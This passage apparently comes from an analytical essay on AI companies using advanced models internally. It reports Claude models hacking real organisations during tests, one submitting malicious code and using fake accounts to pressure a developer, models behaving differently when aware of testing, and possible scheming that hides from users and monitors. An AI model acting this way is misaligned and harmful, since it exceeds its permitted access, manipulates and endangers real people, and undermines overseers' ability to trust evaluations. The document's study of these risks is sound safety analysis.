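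Anthropic's incidents involved models at different stages of development and release. In four cases, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's computer systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had given them access. In one case, the restricted model Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Another case, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what had happened, but judged that the models had recklessly pursued their tasks and dismissed evidence that the systems were real.

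The search for these cases shows how long misbehaviour inside a company can go unnoticed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

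Using Claude to check Claude makes sense when there are 9.2 million transcripts to read, but it works only if one copy will report another. A commenter on Grace's post quoted the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who proposed in 2007 that AIs should monitor one another because people would be too slow. Such monitoring is safer if the monitor is a different model with different faults.

The UK's AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when it tested the model's hacking ability in July. The model was supposed to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it. AISI said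 no harm resulted.

When AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the developer was a real, unconnected person, the model attacked just as often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. So a model can recognise that an action is wrong and take it anyway, as many of the Hugging Face agents did.

Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also mentioned being tested more often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, the newer models might behave worse in real work. Researchers could check this by comparing runs in which a model mentions being tested with runs in which it doesn't, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning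 it.

In all of these incidents, the models were trying to succeed at narrow tasks, not to take over anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a task. But an AI that wanted power would need some of the same abilities, such as deceiving people, getting into computer systems and coordinating with other copies of itself.

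All the incidents happened in training or testing rather than in a customer's ordinary work. This is some evidence that an AI is more dangerous inside the company, before or after release, than when customers use it, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's four tests and AISI's ran without the safeguards that the company puts on the models it sells, and a model in a hacking test is supposed to break into things. Companies also examine their own tests much more closely than anyone examines what customers' agents do.

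### What outsiders can judge

METR has looked more closely at AI companies' internal use of AI than almost any other outsider. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial assessment, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, of the risk from AI agents working inside their companies.

In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The models included one that Anthropic used only internally and considered slightly more capable than Mythos 5. The researchers agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards.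 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

An AI's limited ability is only a temporary protection, and hoarding can weaken it, because a company that keeps its AI in-house so that the AI can improve itself is working to remove that limit. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

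The reviewers based their assessment only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

METR had much wider access for two assessments it published in November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping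 competitors, but METR could still publish its main conclusions.

The public could check less of METR's evidence when METR had better access. Other experts now have to trust METR's judgement on how fast a hoarder's AI is improving itself, which is the question that matters most in a hoarder's case. METR employee Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), sees a more basic difficulty, which is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. A good score on a safety test may mean only that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

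Inspectors can still find specific faults. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, also of METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. A company that hoards its AI could allow inspections like this without selling anything. So far, Anthropic and OpenAI have largely decided for themselves how much outsiders may see.

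### Finding faults and withdrawing models

Releasing a model lets many more people find its faults. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 10 million conversations. Staff who have 100,000 conversations a day with the model would take an average of 100 days to see it, while customers who have 100 million would see it about ten times a day. Some customers would complain, and the company could correct the fault before giving the model more power.

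But a company may already have enough test transcripts for a fault that rare to show up. It would appear about 48 times in 481 million transcripts if it were as common in tests as in conversation. Customers are more useful because they don't work for the company and use the model in ways its staff never considered. A journalist or competitor also has reasons to publicise a fault that an employee might prefer to keep quiet.

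Customers are much less likely to catch an AI that is scheming. It would have no reason to reveal itself while helping someone write a letter, and customers can't give it the most important opportunity, to train its own successor. Selling the model for a year might therefore make its developer more confident without making the AI any safer to use for research. Testers with access to the company's internal systems could examine the AI where it would have that opportunity.

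Release also lets people misuse the AI. Someone could deliberately give it a harmful goal, which would make it dangerous even if its developer had trained it perfectly. A seller can screen out some of these requests, but not all.

Withdrawing a faulty model is usually easier when nobody outside the company depends on it. OpenAI's September pause affected models that had no customers, whereas hundreds of millions of people lost access when Anthropic switched off Fable 5. They managed for 18 days, so people in 2026 could still do without a widely used AI. That could change if hospitals and power companies came to depend on one.

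A company that hoards its AI can become dependent on it too. If the AI does most of the research, the company may have few people left who understand how its systems work, and a pause would stop nearly all its work while rivals carried on. The AI might also be running the software meant to shut it down. So Anthropic's spokesperson was right to tell Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

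A company could get most of the benefit of release with fewer drawbacks by having outsiders test each model before it does any research on its successor, and then selling it in stages. The testers would need to see how the AI behaves with the access it will have inside the company, and be free to publish what they find. Staged sales would expose the more ordinary faults while the company could still withdraw the model without much disruption. Neither step would prevent the gradual loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because a model that passes every test can still make the people it replaces unnecessary.
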